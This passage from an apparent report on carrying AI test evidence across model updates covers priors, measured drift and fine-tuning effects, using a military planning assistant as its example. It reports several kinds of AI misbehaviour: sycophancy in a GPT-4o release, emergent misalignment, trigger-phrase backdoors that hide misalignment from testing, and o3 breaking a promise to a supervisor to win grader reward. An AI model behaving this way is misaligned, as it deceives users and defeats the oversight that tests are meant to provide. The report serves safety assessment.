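When c is below about 0.75, the assistant needs more episodes than the 2,994 it would need if the team discarded the old record and started from a flat prior. The comparison is not quite fair, because a flat prior is itself an assumption that a strictly conservative assessor would not accept. Still, merely believing that the new version is more likely than not to be no worse saves no episodes. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for ordinary bug fixes, since programmers improve software more often than they damage it. At that value, the headquarters would have to run almost twice as many episodes as it would if it started from the flat prior.

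*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reports a similar result for cars. The target is a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers, and the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support that claim. The new version needs no further miles if it is certainly no worse, 19 million if c is 0.99, and 170 million if c is 0.8. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design before any road tests, but has only the comparison with the old version to support the new one.

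### When a long clean record raises the requirement

"Probably no worse" can also mean different things, and Salako and colleagues analyse several of them. The simplest is a single overall probability, φ, that B is no worse than A. A more demanding form gives the probability that A is good, to some stated level, and B is no worse. In another, B has the same chance of being no worse whether A is good, middling or poor. These forms lead to different amounts of testing. The choice between them has to rest on the evidence, and Salako and colleagues warn assessors that picking the one with the most convenient result is unethical and dangerous.

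They compare the forms with a reference case of a single system. An assessor who is 90% confident that it fails less than once in 10 billion runs needs 75.5 million clean runs to claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 100 million. Now suppose that the assessor has the same 90% confidence in both A and B, and is 95% confident that B is no worse. For the plainest form of the statement, their formula gives:

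| Clean runs of A | Clean runs of B needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

In the middle of this range, the old record saves a lot of testing. But it saves none if the 90% confidence covers only A and A has completed 75.5 million clean runs, because B then needs about 79 million, more than the reference case requires.

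The results at both ends of the table look strange. After one clean run of A, B needs more testing than it would without any evidence from A. This happens because the stated beliefs allow some of the probability that B is excellent to come from cases where A is hopeless, and A's first success rules those cases out.

The worst-case prior includes a 5% chance that A is nearly perfect while B just misses its target. If A's failure rate were one in 10 billion runs, it would have only a 47% chance of completing 7.55 billion runs without a failure, but a nearly perfect A would almost certainly complete them. A's clean record therefore makes it more probable that A is nearly perfect and, because the prior pairs the two, that B misses its target. Beyond about 460 million clean runs of A, this effect outweighs the benefit of A's record.

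Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience does not support such a belief. They answer that nothing the assessor has said rules it out. If the worst case seems absurd, the assessor should therefore look for evidence that would rule it out, such as evidence that B's chance of being no worse than A does not depend on how good A is.

The problem also goes away if the assessor judges c after seeing A's record, as in the assistant's case. With 30,000 clean old episodes instead of 3,000, the requirement at c = 0.9 falls from 1,660 new episodes to 776, and it never falls below 747 however long the old record is. But the strange result makes some sense, because an excellent old version is harder to match, and a headquarters that has just seen such a record should probably be less confident that the next version will be no worse.

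A long clean record can also mislead because the runs may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* allows a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated, so that successes come in clusters. The worst-case confidence then rises as clean runs accumulate, peaks and eventually falls towards zero, because clustering explains a very long clean streak just as well as high reliability does. The possibility of correlation is a serious concern for a team that runs near-copies of the same planning task thousands of times.

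### The possibility of a perfect system

The floor disappears if the assessor gives some probability to A having no faults at all, and therefore a failure probability of exactly zero. Reliability engineers call this the *probability of perfection*. Suppose it is 50% and the other beliefs are the same as in the earlier example, with 99% confidence that A's failure probability is below 0.001 and c equal to 0.9. After 10,000 clean runs of B, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000037, whereas before it stayed at 0.001. With a 95% probability of perfection, it is 0.0000061.

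A perfect system passes every test, so each clean run makes perfection more likely relative to any fixed nonzero failure probability. Some of this belief in A's perfection carries over to B. If A is perfect with probability 0.5 and B is worse than A with probability 0.1, then both are perfect with probability at least 0.4. This lower bound is above zero only when the probability that A is perfect exceeds the probability that B is worse. If A were perfect with probability 0.05, there would be no such guarantee, because B could be worse in every case where A is perfect.

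Bishop and colleagues describe evidence that could justify such a belief. An expert might say that a system's makers may have got it completely right because it does something very simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification. Another expert might know that a system is "too complex to be correct" but be fairly confident that it will hardly ever fail. The mathematics also works for this second belief, in an extremely low failure probability, but they think real experts would be more comfortable making the claim about the simple system.

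### Whether this carries over to language models

A language model is one of the systems that are too complex to be correct. Nobody can check its weights against a specification of harmless planning advice. Most deployed models choose their words at random, so even a bad recommendation usually has some small probability. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a keynote paper on software assurance, describes the foundation of generative AI as "statistical rather than formal". A headquarters could still believe that a model's failure probability is tiny, but it would need test evidence for that belief, and it doesn't have enough.

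Belief in perfection is more plausible for simple software around the model. For driverless cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* proposes basing this confidence on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The planning assistant could have a short program that checks the coordinates of every proposed target against a list of protected sites and rejects any plan with a target too close to one. Engineers can verify that program, and its code stays the same when the model is updated.

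The belief would then cover only that kind of harm, and only while the program can read the plans. The same study notes that when the learned part of a system changes, the failures that the safety part has to catch also change. If the new model starts to name targets by street address, a program that looks for coordinates may miss them.

The general case for reusing old evidence does not depend on perfection. Salako and colleagues are most disturbed by wasting that evidence when the required reliability is so high that a system's own clean record is rarely enough. This also applies to language models, because a headquarters that needs 29,956 clean episodes to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may get a new model before it has run them. But their premise that small changes rarely do great damage comes from conventional engineering.

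The grounds they give for confidence in improvement apply unevenly to language models:

- **A better development process.** A vendor may well have improved its training methods. As Salako and colleagues point out, this is evidence about the general run of systems that each process produces, and a particular new system can still be an unusually poor product of a good process.
- **Repaired faults in an otherwise identical system.** This suits a corrected tool or database, but not retraining, which can change any answer.
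- **An added safety monitor.** A filter that only blocks plans supports a value of c close to 1, with a little doubt left for design mistakes and for blocked plans that the assistant rewrites until they pass.

If the update adds a filter and c is 0.99, the assistant would need 259 clean episodes. For a vendor's retrained model, the evidence so far gives no reason to set c much above 0.5, since newer models misbehaved more often than older ones in four of nine product families. That evidence comes from other models on other tasks, so a headquarters with its own records of past updates could estimate c better. At c = 0.5, the headquarters would be better off testing the new model from scratch.

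The driverless-car calculations in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* cover a thorough retraining of the car's learned parts, but they take the value of c as given. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of reusing either all the old evidence or none. They work through an example in which an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, where weather and traffic data can support the belief that the new conditions are no worse. They leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, to future work.

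## How much does behaviour change when a vendor updates a model?

A discount factor, a probability of a bad update and a confidence in improvement are all guesses about how much one version differs from the next. Researchers have measured such differences, though mostly on tasks very different from military planning. Their results show that a test record can still apply to a new version in one respect but not in another. The average failure rate may stay the same while the failures move to different tasks, and both the rate and the affected tasks may stay the same while a very rare failure becomes common.

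The best-known early measurement is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, partly because it had become less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys.

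Some disagreement between two tests is normal even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found repeated tests of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A fall of 33 points is far outside that range. On this task, a prior built from the March results would have been much too optimistic for GPT-4 and too pessimistic for GPT-3.5.

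### Small gains and large item churn

An update can change a model's individual answers much more than its average score. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a standard test of academic knowledge, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. One pair was Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a minor update, and the other was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, a new generation. All four have seven or eight billion weights, far fewer than the commercial models a headquarters would probably buy. Each model answered each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

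Ten answers give each question a success rate between 0 and 1. To separate real changes from luck, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved:

RCI = (new success rate − old success rate) / S

Cacioli estimated S, the standard error of the difference, from how well one random half of the ten answers agreed with the other half. A question has changed reliably if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In practice, a shift of two answers in ten was enough. *Item churn* is the share of questions that change reliably in either direction.

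| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Item churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |

The average gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points are small because much larger gains and losses mostly cancelled out. More than half of the questions showed no change because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Of the remaining Qwen questions, 86% changed reliably.

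The churn figures are rough. Elsewhere in the study, Cacioli counts 321 improved and 270 worsened questions for Llama, which would put its churn at 30%. S is also an average over all the questions, including the many whose answers never vary, so it understates the chance variation in the rest. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right both before and after an update, its score out of ten on that question will still change by at least two about half the time.

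The larger shifts are harder to attribute to chance. For half of the Llama questions whose scores changed, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least five. A question with a steady 50% success rate would shift that much by chance only 4% of the time. For half of the Qwen questions whose scores changed, the shift was at least nine.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance would produce. Qwen got worse on 254 questions, which did not exceed the threshold of 299. But deciding the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes by coin toss gives almost exactly the same threshold, so the comparison seems to test whether losses outnumber gains rather than whether the changes are real.

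Regression to the mean explains part of the pattern. If the old version nearly always got a question wrong, the score for that question has little room to fall. It may also have been low partly through bad luck, which a second test is unlikely to repeat. Among the Llama questions with the lowest starting scores, 163 improved and none worsened, while among those with the highest, 105 worsened and none improved. But regression should affect every subject in much the same way, and each model got worse in only one subject, Llama 3.1 in physics and Qwen 3 in law, while improving in the other three.

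For both pairs, the old average was within three points of the new one on the same mix of questions, so it would have been a good prior. It would have been a worse guide for a user whose work was all physics or all law. A headquarters that reuses an old average should at least check whether the new version is worse at the tasks the headquarters does most.

Unlike these, the planning assistant's record contains no failures. None of its 3,000 tasks can improve after an update, so nothing can offset any new failures. The Llama results give some idea of how often perfect scores last. Llama 3 got 1,430 questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and 382 of them (27%) had a mixed score under Llama 3.1. Some of this is luck, since a model with a 95% success rate on a question will get it right ten times in a row 60% of the time. The headquarters has even less information about each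 task if it ran each one only once.

A *negative flip* is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Engineers usually count flips by comparing a single answer from each version, with randomness turned off. For Llama, Cacioli found that this method missed 42% of the questions that had changed reliably, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged could have been due to chance. Developers can train a new version to avoid negative flips, and Cacioli cites a method that removed up to 40% of them, but a customer would have to ask whether the vendor had used such a method.

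### Harmful responses across four vendors

Exam questions mostly test capability, but the headquarters is also worried about disposition. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) measured harmful responses directly. Twenty-six professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts seeking help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and each of these had a counterpart that combined text with an image. The researchers gave all the prompts to four commercial models and later to those models' successors. Human raters scored the harmfulness of each response on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written it.

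The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Vendor and models | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| Mistral: Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Alibaba: Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% |

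Harmful responses became more common at two vendors and less common at the other two. OpenAI's increase came entirely from prompts with images, so a team that tested only text would have seen a slight decrease. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than their predecessors. This change may be deliberate, since vendors also try to reduce needless refusals.

The vendors ranked in the same order in both generations, with and without images. Claude had the lowest attack success rate, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. A comparison between vendors may therefore remain useful after the rates are out of date.

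The size of the increases is uncertain. Ford and colleagues give much lower starting rates for some models in their text than in their results table. The text gives, for example, less than 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and between 4% and 7% for GPT-4o. By those figures, GPT's rate on text prompts rose as well. The first round also used 17 raters and the second used 12, and a stricter panel could raise a model's measured rate even if the model had not changed.

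This uncertainty has a large effect on a prior. Claude's harmful responses rose from 9% to 19% in the table. If the assistant's harmful recommendations rose in the same proportion, the appropriate discount factor would be 9/19, or 0.47, and the headquarters would need 1,573 new clean episodes. With the lower starting rate, the increase is more than sixfold, so the discount factor would be below 0.16 and the headquarters would need more than 2,500.

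The results also suggest that a 20% chance of a bad update may be too low. Two of these four vendors' models got worse, as did four of nine product families in the earlier benchmark of constraint violations. If the feared failure probability is 1 in 900, raising the chance of a bad update to 50% increases the number of clean episodes required from 1,991 to 3,356, which is more than the assistant would need with a flat prior and no old record.

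Both calculations assume that rare failures on ordinary requests change in the same way as common failures on hostile requests, and Ford and colleagues' data cannot test this. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes would have a 48% chance of completing 726 episodes without a failure.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Behaviour can change even when a customer stays with one model name. Some names, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, refer to whichever version the vendor currently prefers. Others include a date or refer to a fixed snapshot of the weights, but the weights are only part of the configuration. A router may decide which model handles a request or how long it reasons. A filter may block a request before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user.

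The serving software can also affect the answer, because it processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the computer rounds its calculations. When two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

A model's answers can vary without any update. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly with the randomness setting at zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and 9% for a Llama model on Nicholson's own hardware. This small study compared only wording, so many of the differences may have been harmless, but it shows that one changed answer is poor evidence of an update.

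The largest change under one model name appeared in a test of long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusions or conspiracy theories through 14 conversations of 20 turns each. They compared their October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with August results on the same 14 opening prompts from Spiral-Bench, an earlier benchmark. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and encouraging delusions were about ten times as common as protective ones such as disagreeing with the user. By October, the protective behaviours were more common by a similar margin. Results for the equivalent GPT-4o name stayed roughly the same.

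OpenAI can point that name at a new version at any time, so this does not show that a fixed model changed. Unnoticed differences between the two test runs may also have contributed. Still, old failures can become out of date as easily as old successes, and a customer who kept relying on the August record in October would have badly underestimated the model.

Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between two ways of reaching what OpenAI presents as the same model. GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the API, the interface that other software uses. If the headquarters tests the assistant through one interface and staff use it through another, it may be testing a different configuration from the one they use, even before any update.

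A dated model name gives more protection, but behaviour under it can still change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest, keeping the pitch the same while varying the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini tested GPT-4.1 under the same dated name in September 2025 and again a year later, with 5,400 requests and the same prompts each time. The model gave more money to founders from elite universities in both years, but this advantage was about a fifth smaller the second time. The overall pattern of biases also changed by more than chance would explain.

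The prompts cannot account for the difference. Facchini regards a change in how OpenAI served the model as an interpretation, not an established cause. In 2025 the testing software did not record which model the provider reported using, so the evidence for that year's model is the name in the program's code.

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Every model Facchini tested favoured elite universities in every run, including the successors to models that vendors had withdrawn. A prior for a new version could therefore assign high probability to a bias in the same direction while leaving its size uncertain.

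*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same moral dilemmas in June and August 2026 and found a sharper contrast. Anthropic says this model name refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. It allows for changes to routing, safety classifiers and sampling, which it expects to cause "minor differences".

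With reasoning turned off, one measure of the effect of option order on the answers roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of the effect of asking whether the model opposes an action, instead of whether it approves, stayed at −0.273. The halving comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found a similar decline. On the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials and in none of the August trials. It also began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas.

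Huang's measurements show that the model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, but they do not show why, and Huang leaves the cause open. For a headquarters, the difference between the two measures is more useful than the cause, because a team that rechecked only the second would have concluded that nothing had changed.

There is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o received a *silent update*, a change that the vendor does not announce, in June 2026. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge answers written in different styles, while a program learned which styles GPT-4o preferred. In May, the preferences the program learned on one type of task strongly affected its choices on another. The measure of this effect averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions, where zero means no effect. When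 Liu repeated the test in June, all eight repetitions gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

The measurements do not establish that OpenAI changed the model. Liu's requests went through a reseller, which could have sent them to a different model. Eight results of exactly zero are also suspicious, because random variation should have produced some small effects. A fault in the connection or in the program that read the replies could explain the zeros. Liu discarded another set of GPT-4o results from the same study, also all zeros, as a data artefact. On 27 June the effect was back at full strength through a different reseller, so if OpenAI had changed the model, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks. The case reveals little about GPT-4o, but it suggests that a headquarters should treat any reseller as part of the configuration.

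### What stayed the same

Repeated tests also show a good deal of stability. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. For the Claude and Gemini configurations, scores per action differed on average by about 0.3 to 0.4 points between two runs on the same day, and by about 0.5 to 0.6 between runs 25 days apart. Scores from different chatbots on the same day mostly differed by 0.7 to 0.9, so waiting almost a month usually changed the answers less than switching chatbots did.

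Vasilyev also identified three changes that left little or no trace in the chat interface. Mistral's scores shifted in the middle of the month and stayed different. The other two changes were temporary. Claude Sonnet 5's scores changed on exactly the six days when it gave a later training cutoff than usual. Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor's release. A team that ran its whole test during either temporary change would have measured a configuration that was gone a few days later.

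Stability can also depend on the type of task. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code for databases and logins generally kept working, while answers that had to follow a strict data format often broke. This could matter for the planning assistant if a separate program reads target coordinates from its plans. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, although the model name had not changed. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests an unannounced infrastructure change, but ordinary randomness could also explain it.

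Huang measured stability more precisely by sending identical prompts to the same model weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5's matched 98.8% of the time after two. These results are good evidence for reusing an estimate of a common behaviour. They are much less reassuring about rare harm, because Haiku's 2.5% rate of changed answers is 25 times the assistant's target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Most of those changes may be harmless, but the overall agreement rate cannot show that all of them are.

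### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

An update can also pass its tests because none of them measures the behaviour that changed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

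According to OpenAI, the new version did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial may even have favoured a sycophantic model, since people often like being told they are right.

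OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the adjustments had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This behaviour was common, but the release tests did not measure it. A longer test of the same kind would not have detected it either, and a prior built from earlier results on those tests would not have accounted for it. An update could similarly make the planning assistant more inclined to agree with the officer who wrote the request, and it might then approve a reckless timetable that the old version would have questioned. Reviewers who checked only for strikes near protected sites would record that plan as a clean episode, and the old version's record would appear to carry over perfectly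 to the new one.

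## What does fine-tuning do to behaviour that was tested before it?

A headquarters that fine-tunes its own planning assistant at least knows what the training data contained. Suppose it trains the assistant on 2,000 past supply orders so that fuel and ammunition estimates follow the headquarters' format. No order mentions a target or a hospital, so the team might expect its 3,000 clean episodes to remain valid for everything except supply.

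Experiments on other models give little reason for that confidence. Fine-tuning on narrow data has sometimes changed how models respond to harmful requests in subjects, and even languages, that the training data didn't include. The size of the effect varies widely, and part of it comes from mistakes in measurement.

### Why narrow training has distant effects

Developers who fine-tune a language model cannot list which behaviours the change might affect, because the same weights produce every answer. A programmer who patches a function may overlook some effects, but can at least search the code for everything that calls it.

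Training works by reducing the *loss*, a number that is high when the model finds the desired answer unlikely. For each example, the training program calculates a *gradient*, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A step on example A also changes the loss for an answer to some other request, B, by approximately:

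change in loss for B ≈ −η × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

Here η is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the sum is positive, training on A makes the answer to B more likely, and if that answer is a harmful plan, the assistant has become slightly more dangerous. The effect is zero only if the terms happen to cancel, which training on supply orders does not ensure.

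Methods that train fewer weights have the same problem. Many teams use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. These typically make up less than 1% of the total, according to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. But the program adds them to layers that process every request.

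Shared weights explain how an effect can spread, but not why many small effects add up to a recognisable change in behaviour. One explanation is that training strengthens general tendencies along with specific answers. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models by the internal computations that influence their actions, and choosing descriptions that match how training works. For example, a tendency to give officers whatever they ask for would produce good answers to supply requests, so training on those requests might strengthen it. The same tendency would be harmful when an officer asks for a reckless strike.

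Even a gentle fine-tune can change a model's answers on other tasks. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 medical exam questions in a single pass. On four other tasks, 3.56% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. Vendor updates show the same pattern of item churn, but here the training data was a few hundred harmless questions.

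### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. This was a problem for companies that offered fine-tuning, because screening the training data for harmful content would not prevent it. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise later research as showing that as few as 100 harmless examples can do severe damage.

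They also examined how the damage builds up. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safe ones, and recorded the direction in which each copy's weights moved. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions, and its weights moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one.

The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 early on, while the weights were moving fast, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed. If the planning assistant behaved like this, a safety test halfway through training would give false reassurance about the finished version. Two small fine-tunes might also each look harmless alone but together move the weights past the point where safety collapses.

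The direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's weights seems to matter more than how far it moves them. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automated judge flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before the training and 17.9% after it. When the researchers changed the original weights at random by the same amount, they detected no increase.

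The judge found no clear change in English, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem. Removing the Korean examples from the training data made no detectable difference to the result in Korean, where the flagged rate still rose to about 18%. A headquarters that works with allies in several languages therefore cannot limit its retesting to the languages it trained on.

Most fine-tuning on harmless data does less damage than the worst cases suggest. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only modest deterioration with ordinary harmless data. They explain larger effects by how the model would have responded to the training requests before fine-tuning. If it would have refused a harmless request and the training data contains a helpful answer, fine-tuning teaches it to stop refusing. It may then stop refusing harmful requests as well.

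They found that two conditions both had to hold. The gap between the model's original refusals and the answers in the training data had to be large, and the model had to have no easy way to fit the examples by learning a narrow exception to its usual behaviour. In one comparison, the original model refused more than 90% of the requests in each of two training sets. After training on the set that allowed a narrow exception, it complied with 5% of harmful requests, and after training on the other, it complied with 69%. They ran each case only once and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, but the difference is too large to come from a few ambiguous replies.

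Military fine-tuning could meet the first condition by accident. A commercial model may refuse legitimate requests to plan an ambush or choose ammunition, and a headquarters may fine-tune it so that it answers them. The team can check for this before training by giving the original model the training requests and counting its refusals. Many refusals would be a good reason not to carry over old evidence about refusals, even if every training example is lawful and harmless. The supply orders would probably produce few.

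### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also affect behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions that were not about programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. Some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

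Flawed code alone did not produce the effect. A version trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Both the original model and the security-class version learned to write flawed code, but only the original learned to deceive the user. A plausible explanation is that the training strengthened a general tendency towards malice or deception, which would fit the examples as well as a narrow habit of writing bad code.

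The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, and weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini showed almost none unless it was asked to answer in a format that resembled code. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It was misaligned only when the phrase was present, so testing without the phrase would not have revealed the misalignment.

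Later experiments produced the effect more easily. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice instead of code, and obtained misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. It found the effect even in a model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect, which is further evidence that a little training can change a lot of behaviour.

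A headquarters is unlikely to train its assistant on sabotaged code, but the past orders it trains on might include some that concealed risks from subordinate units or ignored the rules on protected sites. The experiments do not show how many such orders, mixed with thousands of good ones, it would take to do harm, so the team would do better to remove them than to guess at a safe number.

Distant effects can also be beneficial. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes training a model mostly on standard tasks, with a small share of examples that rewarded good conduct. The model's behaviour improved well beyond the situations in those examples. If a headquarters fine-tunes its assistant for caution, its earlier tests may therefore understate how safe the assistant now is.

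### Predicting one update from another

An organisation that fine-tunes regularly might treat its next update as safe if the last ten did no harm. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem for systems that train models automatically and have to decide which past successes to repeat.

The study examined 24 updates to Qwen3-4B, eight each for financial reasoning, database queries and calling other software. For each update, it compared two versions of the model whose training differed only in the change under study. It measured performance on the target task and used two scores for *retention*, which here meant how well the model still followed instructions. Eleven of the 24 updates improved performance on their target task, and only three of those also improved both retention scores.

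A team that looked only at the target task would have approved updates that caused large losses elsewhere. One database update gained 2.25 points on its target but lost 22.7 and 18.7 points on the two retention scores. An update for calling software gained 1.35 points but lost 11.1 and 8.2.

These scores do not measure safety, and the results come from one small model. But instruction-following is relevant to harm if the planning assistant's system prompt contains the rule against strikes near hospitals. The figure of three in 11 excludes updates that changed neither score, so it is not an estimate of c, the confidence in improvement.

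The same study tested more directly whether an update's past success predicts its future success. Of the 24 candidate updates, eight were harmful, meaning that they worsened the target task, reduced retention too much or failed to run properly. Approving every update would have been wrong a third of the time. A rule that relied only on how well each update had worked on an earlier version of the model approved 19, of which six (32%) were harmful, so past success was almost useless for avoiding harm.

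Li and colleagues got better results with a rule that also checked whether the circumstances matched, considering the current model, the data and the evaluation method. The rule rejected clear conflicts and called for a short training trial in doubtful cases. It approved 14 updates, two of which were harmful. With numbers this small, chance could explain its advantage over a simpler scoring rule. In a separate check, short trials on the current model, using about a fifth of the full training budget, predicted the direction of the final change in 20 of 24 cases.

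*Third Eye* (2026) found that after a model had received an update that passed a check, a further update could make it substantially worse. The five models tested had three to eight billion weights, and the size of the decline differed between them. Each update used only two corrected examples, so the results may not apply to larger fine-tunes, but they suggest that an update's effect depends partly on the updates before it.

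This limits the usefulness of any hierarchical models and mixture priors that a headquarters might build from its own fine-tuning history. Past fine-tunes help predict the effects of the next one only if the starting model, data and training settings are similar. For example, twenty harmless fine-tunes on supply orders would reveal little about whether a first fine-tune on targeting would be harmless.

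Even comparable updates provide evidence slowly, because each one counts as a single observation. By the zero-failure rule, ten harmless updates in a row show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a bad one is below 26%. The headquarters would need 14 in a row to support the 20% figure in the earlier mixture prior, and it would have to test each one thoroughly enough to know it was harmless.

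### Changes in what a model aims at

The most worrying change for test evidence is one that makes a model behave better under test than in use. This could happen through *reinforcement learning*, which vendors use heavily. In this form of training, a grader, usually a program, scores the model's outputs, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model could learn to do the task its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

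Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of an authority, such as OpenAI's leadership. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one behaviour and an authority that preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies behaved differently, the difference showed which side the model followed.

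In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial questions of style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training.

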